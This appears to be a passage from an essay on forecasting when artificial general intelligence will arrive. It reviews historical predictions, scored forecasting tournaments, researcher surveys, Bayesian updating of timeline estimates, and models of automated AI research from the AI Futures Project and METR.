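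A survey avoids some of this selection because the people running it record every answer. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near the field, when computers would show adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 (the total is 101% because of rounding). Nearly three in five therefore gave dates that have now passed. These scientists were too optimistic on the whole, but most expected to wait more than two decades, much longer than the famous quotations suggest.

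Muehlhauser concluded that there was real hype about AI from 1956 to 1973, but that people now remember it as greater than it was. He thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Researchers themselves coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against expecting too much. He thinks that at the time, after less than 15 hours of study and a few conversations with Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them, but that after 40 hours he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce.

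The same selection happens today. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked only one correct, the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Broader sets of forecasts over the same period mostly underestimated AI, though a reader of these five alone would conclude that people wildly overrate it.

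### Ninety-five dated predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to study old AI forecasts in bulk. Researchers at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, made since the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI that could match human thinking, and Armstrong and Sotala assigned each a single median year.

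In "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To", Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested two popular jokes about AI forecasts. They found no support for the joke that people always predict AI will arrive just before their own death. The other joke is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, and this was the most common kind of forecast. They also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts and as past predictions that had already failed.

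Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had a column for how each prediction was reached, and somebody had apparently taken the entry "expert authority" to mean that the person was an expert. As a result, five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with this explanation.

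Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among people working on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% were for more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers the figures were 27% and 23%, for futurists 47% and 20%, and for everyone else 13% and 50%. People trying to build AGI are the most hopeful, perhaps because they know more or because hopeful people choose that work.

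The right estimate of a wait can stay the same year after year, as with the 20-sided die described earlier, so the joke that AI is always 20 years away is a weaker criticism than it sounds. An estimate that never gets shorter is a mistake only if the forecaster also claimed to be making steady progress towards a fixed target. The mathematician I. J. Good's forecasts look more like an error. In 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he had pushed the date about 16 years later, to 1994 or so.

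The database is also a narrow sample. Muehlhauser looked at 65 of the individual forecasts, after others had removed duplicates and similar problems, and traced 46 to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted Michie's survey of 67 scientists as one prediction, which gives it the same weight as a single remark by Good.

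Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in past long-range forecasts of every kind and found little to learn from them. Many are too vague to judge, and even when the wording is clear, the facts needed to score them can be hard to find. Few forecasters said how confident they were. To learn how good forecasters are, someone has to set the questions in advance, ask for probabilities, and wait for the outcomes.

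### Forecasts that somebody has scored

The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its 2022 tournament, which supplied the extinction estimates mentioned earlier. The 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events over a year or so. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

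| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little of AI, with superforecasters further off, but they expected too much of some other technologies. They forecast that green hydrogen would cost $4.50 a kilogram or less in 2024, when it actually cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times more carbon dioxide from the air than machines actually removed. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that extended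 the current trend.

The institute now polls a panel regularly. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median forecast among 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. OpenAI released an AI proof of one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November.

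A 60% chance by 2040 was a worse forecast of something that happened in 2026 than it sounds, because most of that 60% was for later years. If each year without success leaves the same chance for the next, the chance for the first year was only about 6%. AI researchers who had published at leading conferences were further off. Todd reports that the median forecast of more than 1,000 of them in December 2024 was a solution in about 2054.

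In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had joined the institute's panel in August 2025 and considered himself more bullish than most. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard math problems with answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
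| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
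| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

He blames two mistakes for his own misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also hadn't appreciated that early progress on a test is better measured by ratios than by percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so AI can be much closer to doing well on a test than a near-zero score suggests.

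Forecasters who expected fast progress have a more balanced record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 survey respondents' forecasts for that year. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence, the milestone in Grace's surveys, by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research, somewhat low on simple computer tasks, 20 points too low on cybersecurity, and 7 points too high on fixing real bugs in software. They expected leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But they thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

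At the fast end, *AI 2027* described a scenario in which AI automated its own research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and they raised the figure to about 75% in a July update. Todd puts it at 70–90%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

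The 2016 survey, in which Grace asked 352 researchers to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones, also deserves some credit. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events up to early 2023 and judged the overall forecast "just right". Levermore (2023) found that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The errors went in both directions until language models took off, and since then they have mostly concerned the things language models do.

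### How the researchers' dates have moved

Surveys of AI researchers show how far opinion has shifted. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked specialists when there would be an even chance of human-level machines, and the median answers fell between 2040 and 2050. Grace and her colleagues then asked about a harder milestone, high-level machine intelligence. The even-odds date was 2061 in their 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, and 2047 in 2023.

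The forecast moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys, which were only 14 months apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that time. The forecast date for automating every occupation moved even further, from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, notes that they used mostly identical questions but different samples. About 700 people from two conferences answered in 2022, and 2,778 from six answered in 2023. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends always showing the range of responses and combining the questions about tasks and occupations, because both choices strongly affect what readers take from the results.

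The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has moved in the same direction. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If AGI comes this century, superforecasters now expect it in 2047 and experts in 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The definitions differ, so their forecast may have moved by more or less than 13 years.

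A careful forecaster shouldn't be able to guess which way their own estimate will move next. Someone who expects next year's models to make them move their date earlier already has a reason to move it today. One revision of 13 years could be a fair response to a surprise, but several in a row in the same direction suggest that people are correcting too little each time. Good apparently did this in the 1960s, though his revisions went the opposite way. Todd thinks he had corrected both his mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved after that.

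It is also possible to correct too much. A group that has already moved its date because of past surprises has included them in its new forecast, so a reader who shortens the date again for the same surprises is double-counting. The relevant evidence is how the group has done since it last moved its date. On this, the panellists did only slightly better than before. In late April and early May 2026 they were asked for the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, when the best figure was 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3.1.

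### How much a record should change a forecast

If a group's forecasts are well calibrated, half of the results should come out above its median. Suppose that nine of ten do. Ten results can fall above or below the median in 1,024 equally likely ways, and in 11 of these at least nine are above. A calibrated group would therefore see at least nine above about 1% of the time, so nine of ten looks like strong evidence that the group expects too little.

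This evidence is strong only if the ten questions are independent. Scores on FrontierMath, programming tests and the Olympiad all jumped when laboratories began training models to reason, so one surprise could have raised them all. If the ten questions amount to three independent ones, all three results would land above a calibrated group's median forecast one time in eight.

Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires a rival theory. Suppose the rival is that the group is biased, so that results beat its median 80% of the time, and the reader initially thinks this is 20% likely.

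| How the reader counts the record | Chance if calibrated | Chance if biased | Likelihood ratio | Probability of bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent questions, exactly nine above the median | 1.0% | 26.8% | 27 | 87% |
| Three independent questions, all above the median | 12.5% | 51.2% | 4.1 | 51% |

The second reader should suspect a bias, while the first should be fairly sure of one, and they have seen exactly the same results.

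If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the experts' probabilities would give them a combined chance of about 0.2%, and the superforecasters' about 0.003%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI. If the results all reflected one fact, that language models were improving faster than expected, the ratio would be closer to 2.5, the factor by which the two groups' average probabilities differ. The true ratio is probably nearer 2.5 than 65, because three of the four results were on tests of language models and the fourth, on the Olympiad, also came from language models.

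A forecasting record can look one-sided by chance. Epoch AI scored 421 forecasters, and five of the seven quantities above came out higher than the group's median forecast. A calibrated group would see five or more of seven come out higher about 23% of the time. There is no good reason to think this group forecasts too low in general, though it badly misjudged revenue.

So a reader who wants to learn from a record can go through four steps.

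1. Take every question the group answered, chosen before anybody knew the results. A list that somebody compiled afterwards is worth very little.
2. Put questions together if one cause could have moved them all, and count the groups instead of the questions.
3. Compare how probable the results were if the forecasters were calibrated with how probable they were if the forecasters were biased.
4. Change the expected speed of progress on the kinds of thing the questions covered. Then ask separately whether the AGI date depends on that speed.

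*AI 2027* shows how the last step works. If events happen at 65% of the speed the scenario predicted, each one takes about 1.5 times as long (1/0.65) to arrive, counting from publication in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that the takeoff, which the scenario set in 2027, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push the dates later unless AI sped up the research. By November 2026 they thought it had, and Lifland and colleagues reported that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

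The correction can also shorten a forecast. Someone who expects AGI in 20 years, but whose earlier predictions have come true 1.5 times as fast as they forecast, would cut the wait to about 13 years if the whole error carried over to AGI. If half of it did, the factor would be 1.25 and the wait 16 years. If none did, the wait would still be 20 years.

### Whether errors about tests and revenue carry over to AGI

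Errors in benchmark forecasts may carry over to AGI forecasts because hardly any forecasters have a separate theory of AGI. Most extend their sense of how fast AI is improving until it reaches a level they think is enough. If they underestimated that pace for FrontierMath, they probably underestimated it for AGI too.

The surprises also went beyond school-style tests. The Millennium problems were open questions that experts had failed to answer, and revenue is a separate measure of progress because companies don't pay for benchmark scores. The 421 forecasters were among the most bullish people on AI, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half. Epoch AI notes that combined revenue at the leading companies grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, when many respondents expected it to double or triple.

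Forecasting itself provides another example. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a test that compares AI with superforecasters. Asked when AI would beat superforecasters on the test, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute that runs the test announced that AI had probably reached parity. A year earlier de Neufville, a skilled forecaster himself, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. By August 2026, AI agents held half of the top ten places in a public forecasting contest. Matching superforecasters isn't the same as beating them, but forecasting is a whole professional skill, and even the people who knew it best may have overestimated how long AI would take to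 master it.

Errors on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones, because the two may test different beliefs. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with people's views of long-run risks, from AI or anything else. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored very slightly worse than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily have been chance. If people with early and late dates were about equally accurate about 2025, the 2025 results are little help in judging which dates are right.

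That outcome isn't so strange, because two people can agree about every test score and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil's timeline is longer mainly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how much of a real job AI can do. Tests tend to have clear instructions and quick feedback, which most work lacks. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel made the same point when he said that models get more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. AI revenue in 2025 is a counterexample to the claim about usefulness, but the near absence of effects on GDP and employment so far, which forecasters correctly expected, supports it.

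Both answers seem partly right, and how much each applies depends on the reason behind a person's date. Someone who put AGI in 2050 because they thought AI would need decades to do hard mathematics no longer has that reason and should move the date much earlier. There is much less reason to change the same date if it was chosen because nobody knows how to grade a business strategy, or how to make a model that keeps learning on the job, since the recent surprises have little bearing on either problem. A survey median combines both kinds of forecaster. The researchers who expected a Millennium-type solution in about 2054 also answered questions about AGI, so anyone with their individual answers could check whether the people with the latest dates made the worst misses.

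More evidence will come in 2030, when the next questions from the 2022 tournament are settled. One asks whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has said so, the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts will be 9, which would be substantial evidence that they forecast better. If he hasn't, the ratio will be 0.91/0.99, or about 0.92, so another four years without AGI would reveal very little about which group forecast better.

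## Combining the arguments into one estimate

One way to combine these arguments into a single number is to list the possible answers to what is missing, give each a weight, estimate the chance of AGI under each, and add up the weighted chances. The table does this for AGI by the end of 2036, but only as an illustration, since nobody has measured these weights.

| Possibility | Weight | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 if true | Contribution |
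|---|---|---|---|
| The present method is enough | 35% | 85% | 29.8% |
| One to three ideas are missing | 35% | 59% | 20.7% |
| About six ideas are missing | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| AGI is infeasible this century | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | about 51% |

The 85% leaves room for a war, a crash, a ban or a shortage of chips to hold up a method that would otherwise work. The 59% and the 2% assume that researchers find a missing idea every five years on average. (59% is the average of the chances for one, two and three ideas.)

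A sceptic could accept every chance in the third column and still reach a very different total by changing the weights. With weights of 5%, 25%, 60% and 10%, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

The two totals differ by 31 points, and about 25 of those points come from the weight on the present method. If the sceptic raised that weight to 35% and shrank the others in proportion, the total would rise from 20% to 41%. So two people could agree about brains, birds, computation and Gödel and still reach very different estimates, because they disagree about whether the laboratories already have a method that will work.

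Davidson's base rate gives only 2.6% for the same period. Raising that to 20% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 9, and raising it to 51% takes about 38. Someone who stays at 2.6% must give the present method a weight of no more than 3%, even if they give no weight to one to three missing ideas. That is a strong opinion about today's AI, though it may feel neutral, and the base rate can't justify it because it ignores today's AI. The sceptic's ratio of 9 is easy to defend after a year in which AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A ratio of 38 needs more than three independent pieces of evidence that each triple the odds, and it is debatable whether there are that many.

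### What each argument can change

The existence of the brain, the argument from evolution and the claimed proofs of impossibility affect almost nothing except the weight given to "infeasible this century". A proof that AGI is feasible would raise the hopeful forecaster's estimate only from 51% to 54% and the sceptic's from 20% to 22%, so feasibility is the part of the question that matters least for the date.

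Flight, fusion and protein folding are evidence about how quickly people find what is missing once they have the resources, and so is any sign that AI is speeding up research. The next table keeps both sets of weights and changes only the assumed pace of new ideas.

| Pace of finding missing ideas | Hopeful forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 41% | 12% |
| One every five years | 51% | 20% |
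| One every five years, sped up 1.7-fold | 62% | 33% |

The sceptic's total nearly triples from the top row to the bottom, because most of it depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.

Estimates of computation mainly affect when to expect human-level AI if the present method is enough. Effective compute is growing very fast now and will probably slow after about 2030, so most of the 85% should come early. Evidence about the AI systems themselves, such as their success at proving theorems and their difficulty in learning on the job, changes how likely it is that the present method is enough rather than that ideas are missing.

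Past forecasting errors, such as those Todd compiled, are mainly a reason to expect faster progress on the kinds of things those forecasts covered. They should change how much weight someone gives the present method only if that person's doubts were about those things.

### Mistakes that distort the total

The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the sceptic notices higher programming scores, rising revenue, earlier dates in expert surveys and growing confidence inside the companies, and thinks each doubles the odds that the present method is enough. If the four signs are independent, the odds rise sixteenfold, which raises the probability that the method is enough from 5% to 46% and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from 20% to 48%. If all four reflect the same fact, that models improved quickly, the odds only double and the chance of AGI by then rises to 23%.

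Another mistake is to treat the missing recipe as evidence for one side. Sceptics use it to argue that AGI must be far away, and optimists use it to argue that nothing may be missing. But people would lack a proven recipe today under all four possibilities, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Even if the present method is enough, nobody can be sure of that until it works, just as nobody had a proven recipe for an aeroplane in 1902. The missing recipe does justify spreading probability over several possibilities.

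The correct possibility may also be missing from the list. A forecaster could reserve 10% for a possibility nobody has thought of and scale down the other weights proportionally. If the chance of AGI under that unknown possibility is no better than the base rate, the hopeful total falls from 51% to 46%. If the unknown is a shortcut with a 90% chance of producing AGI by then, the total rises to 55%. Unknown possibilities can therefore shorten timelines as well as lengthen them, though they are usually cited as a reason for longer ones.

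Finally, nobody should pick whichever end of the range they prefer. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts agree that it might not.

### If 2031 passes without AGI

A forecaster should also be able to see from a good estimate how to revise it. Suppose nobody has built AGI by the end of 2031. The hopeful forecaster had put the chance of success by then at 60% if the present method was enough, 33% if one to three ideas were missing, and about zero otherwise. To apply Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the weight on each possibility by the chance of failure under it, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

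| Possibility | Weight in 2026 | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2031 | Product | Weight after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present method is enough | 35% | 40% | 14.0% | 21% |
| One to three ideas are missing | 35% | 67% | 23.5% | 35% |
| About six ideas are missing | 25% | 100% | 25.0% | 37% |
| AGI is infeasible this century | 5% | 100% | 5.0% | 7% |

The products add up to 67.5%, so even the hopeful forecaster thought this failure was about twice as likely as success. The failure wouldn't show that the forecast was foolish, but the forecaster's estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 should drop from 51% to about 27%, partly because the weights have changed and partly because only five years remain. The sceptic's estimate would drop from 20% to about 10%.

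These five years would be more informative than the previous seventy. Failure by 2031 would favour "about six ideas are missing" over "the present method is enough" by 2.5 to 1, whereas the failures from 1956 to 2020 favoured the low end of Davidson's range over the high end by only about 1.5 to 1. The difference arises because the claim that the present method is enough implies something specific about the next few years, which a general expectation that somebody will eventually build AGI does not.

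The reason for a failure also affects how much the forecaster should change the weights. If governments stopped large training runs in 2028, AGI would probably not exist in 2031 whether or not the present method was enough, so the weights should hardly change.

Time without AGI can also make a forecaster less certain about when it will arrive. The AI Futures Project said that another year of data should narrow its forecast on average, but that signs of slower progress might widen it. Such signs would shift probability to later decades, when computation and staff grow more slowly and the possible dates are more spread out.

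### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord starts from the fact that well-informed people still disagree, rather than adding up weights like these. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Ord argues that people who give a narrow range of dates must think their peers have almost no chance of seeing things more clearly than they do, when in fact their peers do so about half the time.

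He also notes that most of the experts have broad distributions. Kokotajlo is famous for expecting AI soon, but the distribution Ord reproduces gives a 28% chance that it arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% in all later terms. A plan that assumed AI would arrive in the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability. Ord suggests that blending the distributions of Kokotajlo, Erdil and Cotra would be reasonable.

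Ord's own figures, from early 2026, are a median of 2038 for AGI and about a one-in-five chance within five years. Blending the two invented forecasters in the same way, with equal weight on each, gives a 22% chance of AGI by the end of 2031, close to Ord's figure, and 36% by the end of 2036. If 2031 passed without AGI, the sceptic's weight should rise to 57%, and the chance by the end of 2036 would be about 17%.

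This is sensible advice for somebody who can't judge the technical arguments, but it has weaknesses. Some of the disagreement exists only because Amodei and Erdil were describing different milestones. Ord's milestone combines AI that could take over the world with AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress, and one might arrive years before the other. He deliberately chose a vague threshold because it is the one that matters for planning. Making a distribution very broad also doesn't determine where its centre should be, so a person still has to go back to the arguments to choose between, say, 2032 and 2060.

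### How the AI Futures Project combines its evidence

By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the process in detail, in three stages. AI first takes over all the coding at a leading company. It then acquires the research taste of the best human researchers, meaning their skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Finally, it improves itself without human help.

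The original model extended the trend in METR's time horizons, with corrections. It slows the trend to account for slower growth in chips and staff, and speeds it up to account for AI's help with research. The trend also speeds up if each doubling of task length is easier than the one before. The group runs the model many times with different inputs. It says that data support only some of these inputs and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

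The forecasters then use their judgement to adjust the results. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved the model's median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unnoticed mistakes. He had made a similar adjustment to the group's previous model and thinks it proved right. Kokotajlo kept the median but widened the range at both ends to allow for unlisted possibilities, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050.

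In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more ways of estimating the date. One extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. The other, which the group likes best, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster software engineers work with AI. In its simplest version the part of the uplift above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate until the uplift reaches 20, so

wait = doubling time × log₂(19 / (uplift now − 1))

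Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2 and the doubling time at 5 months. The wait is then 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. But nobody knows the present uplift very well.

| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | The low end of a METR study | 44 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months |
| 4 | A survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 13 months |

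METR thought its own figure was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join the study. Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement deserves only a little weight, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three. They admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs for the full one. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, trusted the output less. He cut the model's chance of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

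The group's dates have moved quickly:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

The last row is for a harder milestone, so the change is even bigger than it looks. In August the most bullish member of the group had given that milestone only a 50% chance before 2029. Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because they had calculated that AI was speeding up work 1.7-fold. Anthropic's pace had doubled, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of that, so they raised two to the power of 0.8. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation then gives 1.2 to 2.4. The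 forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so the chance that such a system will exist by then is lower.

Several readers also told the AI Futures Project that revenue is a poor measure of AI's ability, since a company can sell more of its product without getting closer to AI that works alone. Another asked why making human coders faster should show that AI can replace them. The answer was that AI takes over more and more of the work until nothing is left for people, which is plausible but assumes that AI can eventually do every part of the job. One reader complained that forecasters who can't persuade each other are unlikely to persuade anyone else, though others found the disagreement informative.

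Lifland explained that disagreement in a reply to readers of the AI Futures Project. In April Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder must be able to complete tasks of about one year, while Lifland thought 125 years. Switching from one figure to the other moved the model's date by only 14 months. Lengthening tasks 125-fold takes about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at Lifland's steady rate of 4.5 months each. The model's delay is shorter largely because it assumes that later doublings come faster. Lifland attributed part of the remaining disagreement to a "pure vibes-level difference".

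That assumption is the main target of METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its author, Thomas Kwa, counts 33 inputs in the AI Futures Model and finds that the one controlling how fast the doublings speed up could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He built a model with eight inputs and no such speeding up. Its core is

growth in *S* per year = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

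where *S* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* the number of human researchers, *C* the computation available, and *f* the share of research tasks that AI can do. The constants α and ζ say how much extra labour and computation help, and β how quickly further improvements get harder. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when *f* is 99%, each remaining task gets a hundred times as much human labour. This helps less than it sounds. If α is 0.25, which is within Kwa's range, a hundred times the labour only about triples research output. But better software raises *f*, which frees more people, and so on.

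The model's median date for AI doing 99% of AI research is late 2032. Dates after 2036 require both that automation comes slowly and that improvements get much harder to find. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the work and describes most of the inputs as educated guesses. He also doubts that anyone could test the model on past data, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. Most of the disagreement is about how likely those exceptions are. Models of this kind mainly calculate how soon automated research arrives if present trends continue, and provide little evidence about how likely the trends are to continue. A sceptic who gives the present method a weight of 5% can therefore accept Kwa's equations and reject his conclusion.

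Kokotajlo replies that the missing ideas may not matter. He names continual learning and learning from less data as the most plausible limits of the present method, but he doubts that AI needs either to speed up research dramatically, and he expects the faster research to supply them soon afterwards. This depends on how much research speeds up. If six ideas are missing and people alone would find one every five years, doubling the pace gives only a 21% chance of finding them all within ten years, as calculated earlier, while a tenfold increase gives more than 99%.
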